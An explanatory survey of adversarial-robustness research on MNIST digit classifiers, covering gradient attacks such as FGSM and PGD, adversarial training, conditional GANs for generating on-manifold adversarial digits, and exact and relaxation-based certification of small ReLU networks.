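# Conditional GANs and MNIST as a testbed for the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

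## What are adversarial examples, MNIST and conditional GANs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, or built from scratch, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the correct class. Researchers have studied adversarial examples under that name since 2013. Much of their work uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and small neural networks trained to classify them. Some studies also use a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), which, once trained, generates new images of a requested digit.

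An MNIST image shows a handwritten digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each holding a number between 0 and 1 (full ink). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of them. To attack it, they shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the signs of the classifier's weights. To a person, the pattern of shifts is a grey mottle with no evident connection to either digit, and an altered 3 is still plainly a 3. The classifier misclassified 99% of the altered digits.

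### Attacking a classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network's answer is, where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the weights, using the gradient with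 respect to them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in a way that increases the loss.

An attacker with no limits could erase the 3 and write a 7, so papers fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change an attacker may make to an image, and state the norm that measures it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the norms in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, however many others changed. If an attacker adds 0.1 to each of 100 pixels, the change measures 100 in L0, 1 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Turning one background pixel to full ink measures 1 in all three. Carlini and Wagner concede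 that none of these norms matches human judgement of similarity well, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

Most attacks on MNIST limit how much each pixel can change (an L∞ budget), often to ε = 0.3. A change that large would be glaring in a colour photograph, but it is tolerable on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, so a reader can still tell ink from background. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, in which no classifier could recognise the digit.

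The cheapest attack that uses the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For each pixel, ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate. Multiplying these signs by ε gives a perturbation that changes every pixel by the maximum the L∞ limit allows, and adding it to x gives the attacked image. The method needs one gradient computation and no search.

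The arithmetic of a linear classifier explains why such a crude step works. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, and the sign of the total determines the label. Suppose there are 784 pixels and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.1, an attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the score falls by 7.84 in total. If the attacker instead chose each direction at random, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it, and the typical net change would be 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. For a starting score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98% in logistic regression, the attack lowers the score to −3.84 and the probability to 2%. Random changes would typically leave the probability between about 97.6% and 98.6%.

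The attack and the coin tosses are the same size in every norm: 784 pixels, a Euclidean length of 2.8, a largest change of 0.1. Only the direction differs. The gap also widens with the size of the picture, because the worst case grows in proportion to the number of pixels n and the random case only to √n. It is a factor of 28 for an MNIST digit and would be about 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. (On a real digit the worst case is milder than the sum suggests, since a background pixel at 0 has no room to go down.)

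Experiments on MNIST had already shown the same contrast between a chosen direction and a random one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to find approximately the smallest L2 change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced the accuracy of their MNIST classifiers to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

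Goodfellow and colleagues generalised from the linear sum, arguing that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. They noted that designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. FGSM's success supported their explanation. At ε = 0.25 it fooled a maxout network (a network whose units each output the largest of several linear sums) on 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Carlini and Wagner later moved in a straight line from clean images to adversarial ones and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

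*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against this explanation. It computed exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another, and found that an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces and that the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This rules out the literal form of the explanation, in which the network is one linear function throughout the neighbourhood of an image. A looser form, in which the network is only approximately linear there, may still hold, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes differ only a little. The sum over many pixels remains the best short explanation of why small changes add up, but it doesn't fully explain how deep networks respond to them.

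Because a network does bend, one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by a small amount α, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may restart it many times and keep the best result. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within ε = 0.3. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they noted that there could be isolated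 points with much higher loss that such attacks would not find.

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest change δ that succeeds. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero or less exactly when the classifier returns the attacker's target label, and c sets how much weight success has against smallness. They find c by repeated bisection, choosing the smallest value at which the attack still works. An attack of this kind, which aims at a particular wrong label, is targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

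Researchers usually summarise such tests by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper estimate of its accuracy against all attacks within that budget, because a stronger attack may cause more errors. On one network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, robust accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, at the same ε. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee a lower bound on accuracy against all such attacks. A certified defence is a classifier with a proof that no change within the budget alters its answer on given images.

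The result also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, as all the formulas above require. A black-box attacker lacks that access and may only be able to submit images and see the network's answers. Such an attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that those made for one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found partial transfer between small MNIST networks. Adversarial digits made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with two layers of 100, while larger random noise caused none. Transfer even occurred between networks trained on different halves of the data.

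The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked versions of its training images. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the ordinary loss with the loss on an FGSM example:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

They generated new adversarial examples throughout training, so the attacks always matched the current weights. For logistic regression, the effect has a closed form in which worst-case training subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the classifier's margin. In the 784-pixel example, this is 0.1 × 78.4 = 7.84, as before. The classifier must therefore classify each digit correctly by at least that margin or keep its weights small. Training on random noise is a poor substitute because the noise mostly cancels out. A maxout network trained on digits with each pixel's value randomly shifted by ±ε still misclassified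 86.2% of FGSM digits.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Each round of training takes a batch of images, runs PGD on every one, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, implies that this adjustment goes in the right direction if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for the networks in use, so the case for the method is empirical. The loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments. With a large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle that narrow set but remained vulnerable to PGD. PGD is the stronger attack but takes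 more computing time, since 40 steps require 40 extra gradient computations for each update of the weights.

### The MNIST digits and a network that reads them

MNIST stands for "Modified NIST". In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test the available systems. NIST collected digits from census field workers, which became the training data, and from high-school students in Bethesda, Maryland, which became the test data. The students' writing was harder to read. Systems that misread under 1% of the census workers' digits misread about 10% of the students', so test scores reflected the change of writers as much as the quality of the system.

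The makers of MNIST mixed the two sources equally in both the training set and the test set. *Cold Case* (2019), which reconstructs the procedure, shows that they divided the student digits by writer, with 250 of the 500 students in the training set and the others in the test set. A network therefore cannot score well on the students' test digits merely by recognising the handwriting of students it was trained on. Each set originally had 60,000 images, but the public version has all the training images and only 10,000 of the test images. The other 50,000 were missing until *Cold Case* recovered them by repeating the processing on the NIST originals.

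The MNIST digits come from NIST scans that were pure black and white. The makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box without changing its proportions, and the smoothing in this step produced grey values along the edges of the strokes. They then placed the digit in a 28 by 28 pixel field with its centre of mass in the middle. The images are therefore very regular, each with one centred object of standard size on an empty background.

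Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed a series of early convolutional networks, called LeNet, to read digits like these. The 1998 version had about 60,000 trainable parameters and read bank cheques. The networks used in robustness research are somewhat larger but of the same type. Carlini and Wagner attacked the one below, which labelled 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. The sizes shown assume that every filter stays inside the borders of the image.

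| Layer | Output | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input digit | 28 × 28 | none |
| Convolution, 32 filters of 3 × 3 | 26 × 26 × 32 | 320 |
| Convolution, 32 filters of 3 × 3 | 24 × 24 × 32 | 9,248 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 12 × 12 × 32 | none |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 10 × 10 × 64 | 18,496 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 8 × 8 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 × 64 | none |
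| Fully connected, 200 units | 200 | 205,000 |
| Fully connected, 200 units | 200 | 40,200 |
| Softmax output | 10 | 2,010 |

A filter in the first layer is a 3 × 3 grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position it multiplies the nine pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so its output is large wherever the picture resembles its pattern, such as a short vertical stroke. Thirty-two filters produce 32 maps, each showing where one filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets every negative output to zero, which makes the network piecewise linear rather than a single linear function.

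The second convolution combines the patterns in the first 32 maps into more complex ones, such as a corner or the end of a loop. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less. Another round of convolution and pooling reduces the digit to 1,024 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every unit, combine these numbers, and the last layer outputs ten logits, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network has about 312,000 parameters.

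Mądry and colleagues used a shallower network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. Under FGSM with ε = 0.3, its accuracy fell to 6.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

### The GAN game

A classifier turns an image into a label, while a generator turns random numbers into an image. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), a way of training generators. In this name, "adversarial" refers to two networks that are opponents during training, whereas in "adversarial example" it refers to an attack on a finished classifier.

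The generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, and computes an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each side improving under pressure from the other. In symbols, training looks for

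min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means an average, first over real images x and then over latent vectors z. The discriminator's training raises this quantity by pushing D(x) towards 1 for real images and D(G(z)) towards 0 for generated ones. The generator's training lowers it by changing G so that D(G(z)) goes up.

In each round of training, the training algorithm draws a batch of real images and a batch of latent vectors, generates images from the latent vectors, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to better separate the real images from the generated ones. It then draws new latent vectors, generates images from them, and sends the gradient back through the discriminator into the generator, adjusting only the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real image, only the direction in which its own images would have to change for the discriminator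 to rate them higher.

In practice, the generator is usually trained to raise log D(G(z)) rather than lower log(1 − D(G(z))). Its first images are so poor that D(G(z)) might be 0.01, where the slope of log(1 − D(G(z))) with respect to the discriminator's final score is only 0.01. The slope of log D(G(z)) at the same point is 0.99. The change keeps the same solution and gives the generator a usable gradient from the first rounds.

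For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of real images at x and q is the density of generated ones. If the two distributions are identical, this equals ½ everywhere, and no discriminator does better than chance. In the GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the only global optimum, where the objective equals −log 4. The proof assumes the generator can produce any distribution, but real generators have a fixed number of weights, and their training may stop well short of the optimum. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes training as a game rather than an ordinary optimisation, because each network's loss depends on the other's weights, which it cannot change. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by changing alone.

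The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different latent vectors to the same or nearly identical images. In the extreme case, every z yields the same convincing 1, which is obvious from a few samples. It is much harder to notice when a generator draws all the digits but leaves out, say, 7s with a crossbar. The training curve is also of little help in detecting mode collapse. *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) trained a convolutional GAN on MNIST and found that the value of the objective was not a useful guide to sample quality. The GAN's best samples were almost indistinguishable from real digits, but many others contained no digit at all.

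### Adding the label

A plain GAN trained on MNIST draws digits, but nobody can order a 7. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this by giving the class label y to both networks:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))]

In a conditional GAN, the discriminator rates pairs of an image and a label. In real pairs the label always matches the image, so a realistic 4 labelled 7 is easy to recognise as a fake, and the generator's loss falls only if its digits are both realistic and of the requested class. If the discriminator did not receive the label, the generator could produce digits of the wrong class without increasing its loss.

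Their generator is small enough to follow from end to end. Suppose a user asks for a 7.

1. A random-number generator draws the latent vector z, 100 numbers between 0 and 1. The label becomes a ten-number code with a 1 in the place for 7 and zeros elsewhere: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.
2. One layer turns the 100 latent numbers into 200 numbers. Another turns the label code into 1,000. Because nine of the ten entries are zero, this second layer simply looks up a list of 1,000 numbers that training has stored for the class 7.
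3. The two lists join into 1,200 numbers, and a further layer of 1,200 units mixes them. Here the general idea of a 7 meets the particulars of this one.
4. The last layer computes 784 numbers and squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function. In rows of 28, they are the picture.

A new latent vector with the same label gives another 7, perhaps thinner or more slanted. Nearby latent vectors give similar digits, and the original GAN paper shows rows in which a 1 gradually turns into a 5 as z moves along a straight line. Every step from z to the picture is differentiable, so we can calculate how the picture, or a classifier's response to it, would change if one of the 100 numbers in z changed slightly.

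This first conditional GAN scored worse on MNIST than an unconditional GAN, with 132 against 225 on a rough estimate of how well the generated digits cover the test set. That estimate is unreliable for images, and Mirza and Osindero offered their results only as a proof of concept.

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the label another role. In their AC-GAN the generator still receives the class c along with z, but the discriminator does not. It has to work the class out, through a second output called the auxiliary classifier. Training then involves two quantities:

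L_S = E[log P(real | real image)] + E[log P(fake | generated image)]

L_C = E[log P(correct class | real image)] + E[log P(requested class | generated image)]

L_S is high when the discriminator separates real from generated images, and L_C is high when the auxiliary classifier predicts the right class. The discriminator and the auxiliary classifier share most of their layers and are trained to maximise L_S + L_C, while the generator is trained to maximise L_C − L_S. The two objectives therefore conflict on L_S but agree on L_C, so the generator does better when its images pass for real and their class is easy to identify. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still gives both the conditional GAN and the AC-GAN in essentially these forms.

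*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) uses a modified AC-GAN. It takes the Wasserstein form, in which the discriminator returns an unbounded score instead of a probability and a penalty keeps its slope close to 1, which makes training steadier. The auxiliary classifier learns only from real images. In the original AC-GAN, it also trains on generated images, with the requested class as the correct label, so it can learn to accept a malformed 7 as a 7.

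### What conditioning adds and what it leaves open

A trained conditional generator can produce an unlimited number of labelled images, whereas MNIST has only 70,000. Given the label 7, the generator produces a new image of a 7 for each new latent vector. Nobody has to label these images by hand, because the label is already part of the input.

The generator also gives an attacker a space to search within one class. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people label correctly and the classifier does not, with no limit on its distance from a real image. The adversarial examples of FGSM and PGD are the special case that lies within ε of a known digit. Farther away, most arrangements of 784 pixels are not digits at all, and nothing guarantees what a person would call the rest. With the generator, an attacker can fix the label at 7 and vary z until the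 target classifier returns something other than 7. This search covers 100 numbers instead of 784 pixels, it can follow gradients, and if the generator is good, every image along the way is a 7. An adversarial example that the generator can produce is called an on-manifold adversarial example, where "manifold" is the mathematical name for the curved surface of images the generator makes as z varies.

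The requested label is only reliable if the generator is good. Conditioning rewards the generator for matching the label on average, but doesn't guarantee that any particular image matches. When Odena and colleagues trained AC-GANs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a strong separate classifier recognized the correct class in only 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real ones at the same resolution. Some of that gap may exist because the classifier hadn't been trained on generated images. Digits are far easier to generate than photographs, but they can also fail to match their labels, so Song and colleagues paid people to label the generated digits that fooled a classifier.

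Correct labels also don't show that the images are varied, since a generator that had memorised one perfect image per class would pass any test of labels. Odena and colleagues therefore compared random pairs of generated images within each class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. By the lenient standard of being more varied than the least varied class of real photographs, they report that the generated images passed in 84.7% of the ImageNet classes. On average, generated pairs scored 0.18 and real pairs 0.05, so the generated images were clearly more alike.

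For the AC-GAN, this has a mathematical explanation. In *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019) split the generator's classification loss into two parts. The first measures the disagreement between the auxiliary classifier and the true relation of generated images to their labels, which should be small. The second is the conditional entropy of the label given the image, or how uncertain the class remains once the image is known. Lowering the loss lowers both, so training penalises the generator for ambiguous images, even where the real data are ambiguous. They prove that the classification loss is lowest when each generated image belongs with certainty to the class that the auxiliary classifier ranks first, even if the generated images as a whole match the real ones perfectly.

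They demonstrated the effect on MNIST by training a generator on two groups of images, one with 5,000 ones and 5,000 zeros and the other with 5,000 twos and 5,000 zeros, using the group as the label. Half of all the images are zeros, and a zero is equally likely to come from either group. As they raised the weight of the classification loss, the AC-GAN generated fewer and fewer zeros. Their own variant, which adds a second classifier to cancel the unwanted entropy term, kept the proportions of digits close to those in the training data at every weight. The survey *GANs Conditioning Methods* (Bourou, Mezger and Genovesio, 2024) describes several other fixes. The most widely used is the projection discriminator, which drops the auxiliary classifier and compares the image's features directly with a learned vector for the label.

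Ordinary MNIST classes overlap much less than those groups do, so the loss should be smaller for them. It would fall mainly on ambiguous digits, such as a 4 that closes at the top like a 9 or a 1 with a long flag like a 7, which are also the digits a classifier is most likely to misclassify. If a search through an AC-GAN finds no adversarial example, the reason may therefore be that the classifier is robust, or only that the generator seldom produces the difficult cases.

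## Why do researchers study robustness on MNIST with small networks?

The first papers on adversarial examples, by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, both used MNIST. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the simplicity of the digits first led researchers to study small changes limited by a norm. Robustness to such changes on MNIST then became a standard benchmark.

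Stronger attacks later broke most early defences, which their inventors had tested against the attacks known at the time. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, note that attackers broke many of the defences proposed in papers at one machine-learning conference before peer review was complete.

The networks that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 resisted attack much better, at least on digits. Their MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack at ε = 0.3. They used the same method on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. This limit was about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the one for MNIST, yet accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8%, which they called "still far from satisfactory".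 They also published their code and invited others to attack both networks in a public challenge, so anyone with a new attack could try it on the same MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and compare the result with PGD's.

The gap between the two datasets became a reason to stay with MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether robust classifiers overlook changes that really do turn one digit into another, so they needed classifiers that were already robust. In 2020, they argued that MNIST was the only dataset on which existing techniques could produce strong robustness to several kinds of norm-limited change. They conceded that it can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but expected the same problem to appear in other vision tasks once strongly robust models existed there. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) had questioned whether MNIST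 was nearly solved, reporting that a leading L∞ defence did little better than converting every pixel to black or white.

### Cheap experiments

Wong and Kolter's method for training a provably robust digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics card, which they estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. At that ratio, ordinary training would take between about 20 seconds and three minutes. PGD training, which adds 40 gradient computations to each update, would take roughly a quarter of an hour to two hours.

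Small MNIST networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train a whole series of them where they might otherwise train one or two networks. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 filters in the first convolutional layer, 4 in the second and 64 fully connected units, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked digits. They concluded that robust classification needs a considerably larger network than ordinary classification. For CIFAR-10 they compared only two sizes, a standard network and one ten times wider.

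Attacks on small networks also take little compute. The strongest PGD attack on the MNIST network took 2,000 gradient computations per digit, or 20 million for the full test set. The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps, although Mądry and colleagues found that other settings made little difference on that dataset.

Theorists also use small networks on MNIST to check their bounds, because the experiments take little compute. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) studied the generalisation gap (the difference between accuracy on training and test images) under adversarial training. Earlier bounds on the extra complexity that attacks add to learning grew with the network's width and depth. Chu proved a bound that contains the product of the layers' weight norms instead of depending directly on width and depth. A deeper network can still have a larger bound if its weights are large.

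To test this, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images, starting with the layer sizes of Mądry and colleagues' network. Chu varied the width, the depth (2, 4 or 6 layers), the input size (196, 784 or 3,136 pixels) and the perturbation budget, under three different norms, with 10 independent runs per budget to give a mean and standard deviation. The gap did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper, and it was larger for the smallest images than for the largest. The design builds on an earlier study of the same question, which makes MNIST the obvious choice for comparison. The training attack took only a single gradient step, so the experiment does not show how the gap behaves against PGD.

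### Few ordinary errors and little dispute over labels

Robust accuracy is lowered both by images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and by images that it gets wrong because of one. On MNIST, the first kind of error is rare enough that the effect of the attack is easy to see. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) examined a digit classifier with an error of 1.89% on clean images and 4.38% under the worst possible attack at ε = 0.1, so the attack caused more than half of the errors. They also examined a CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness at a budget of 8/255. It already misclassified 72.93% of clean photographs, which left an attacker less room to do damage, and the worst attack raised the error only to between 77.29% and 77.60%.

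Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing match the MNIST digits in size and number and take the same compute to process, so low compute alone would not lead researchers to prefer the digits. With the same architecture and ordinary training, Wong and Kolter measured an error of 9.36% on clothing and 1.07% on digits.

The advantage shrinks when the perturbation budget ε is large. Tjeng and colleagues examined several versions of a small digit network, each trained for provable robustness at a different ε. The version trained for ε = 0.3 misclassified 11.40% of unperturbed images, and the version trained for ε = 0.4 misclassified 26.13%.

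Researchers cannot show every attacked image to people, so they normally assume that the original label still applies. Tramèr and colleagues asked groups of people to label digits, and counted a label as changed if more than 70% of the group agreed on a different one. This never happened for unaltered digits. The test is lenient, since a digit that split the group evenly would pass, but it suggests that the original labels are a sound starting point. The labels are less reliable after an attack at ε = 0.3 or more, since people in the same study read some of those attacked digits differently.

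### Exact verification

An attack gives an upper estimate of a network's robustness, but if the network is small, researchers can sometimes find the exact figure by checking every possible change within the budget.

This is possible because ReLU units make the network piecewise linear. If each unit is fixed as on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero), the whole network is a single linear function, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can determine whether any allowed change makes a wrong class score highest. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

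Their solver, Reluplex, tries to avoid checking most of the patterns. It looks for a solution to the linear constraints while allowing some ReLU units to have impossible values, repairs those units as it goes, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repair isn't enough. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that solvers could still take several hours or longer on a single image, even for a network with a few hundred hidden units.

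Tjeng and colleagues made exact verification practical for an entire MNIST test set. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input v, which must lie between l and u, and output r. Its behaviour is then

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ v − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

The constraints force r to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal v when a = 1. The solver may have to try both values of a, which is why its running time can grow exponentially.

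Many units don't need the variable a. If l is at least 0, the unit is on for every allowed change to the image, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Only an unstable unit, whose input could have either sign, needs the variable. The solver therefore starts with quick, rough bounds on each unit's input and computes tighter ones only where the sign is still uncertain. The averages for three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 show how much this helps. "Certified training" here means Wong and Kolter's method, which lowers a provable bound on the loss.

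| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds per image | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| Two convolutional layers, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Four convolutional layers, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 2.73% to 2.74% |

The ranges arise because the solver had a limit of 20 minutes per image, which left some images unresolved. Solving time depends much more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. The largest network has ten times as many units as the PGD-trained one but took a third as long per image. For the first network, the solver found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every test digit, in about 10 hours on eight processors.

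Exact answers also let researchers measure how many adversarial examples the usual attacks miss. On that network, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test digits, missing 27 of the 438 that the solver found. The shortfall grew with the perturbation budget. On the version trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD gave an error of 39.22% when the true figure was 48.98%, so a robust accuracy measured with PGD alone would have been almost ten percentage points too high.

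### Certificates from convex relaxations

A faster but inexact approach replaces the set of outputs that the attacker can reach with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If no point in the larger set changes the label, no real attack can. If some point does, the image may still be safe, but the method can't prove it.

Wong and Kolter obtain the larger set by relaxing each unstable ReLU. In place of the exact rule they require only

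r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of r against v, these three conditions enclose a triangle, and the true ReLU runs along two of its sides. If l = −1 and u = 1, for example, an input of 0 may give any output from 0 to 0.5, whereas a real ReLU gives exactly 0. The conditions leave no on-off choices, so linear programming can find the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each wrong one. If all nine leads are positive, the image has a certificate.

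Solving a linear program for every image and class would still be too slow for training. But each program has a companion program called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the lead. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes a good dual solution. Training can then directly reduce the worst-case loss over the enlarged set.

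At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had a test error of 1.80% on clean images and 4.11% under PGD, and they proved that no attack within that budget could raise it above 5.82%. An ordinary network of the same design had a clean error of 1.07%, but its error rose to 81.68% under PGD, and the same method could not prove a bound below 100%.

Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different relaxation at about the same time, for networks with one hidden layer. Let f be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that an attack succeeds when f is positive. For any attacked image x′ within the budget,

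f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes with respect to all pixels, and the maximum runs over every image within the budget. In a linear classifier the slopes are constant, and this is exactly the calculation that explains why FGSM works. In a network the slopes change as hidden units switch on and off, and finding the worst combination is similar to a known NP-hard problem, that of dividing a graph into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

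They used the standard approximation for that problem, a semidefinite program. It replaces each product of two unknowns with an entry in a matrix and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. The result can be too high but never too low. It depends on the weights, not the image, so one computation for each of the 45 pairs of digits covers the entire test set. Each computation took about 10 minutes.

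Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network of 500 hidden units with a clean error of 4.2%, and proved that no attack at ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The PGD attack raised it to only about 15%. Tjeng and colleagues later lowered the proven upper bound to 30.81%, but their solver couldn't determine whether every image was vulnerable. About 298 of the 500 units were unstable, meaning that a perturbation within the allowed range could switch them on or off. The solver needed 312 seconds per image, longer than for any other network in their table.

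The gap between 15% and 35% could come from a weak attack or a loose proof. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two relaxations on networks with identical architecture, and the results suggest that the proofs can be very loose. For the network trained with the semidefinite bound, the linear-programming bound on the error was 99%. For the network trained with the linear-programming bound, that bound was 26% and the semidefinite bound was 93%, while PGD caused an error of 22%. A poor certificate may therefore mean only that the network was trained with a different bound. Later in 2018, the same three researchers addressed this weakness with a tighter relaxation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The relaxation applies to ReLU networks of any depth, and it gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

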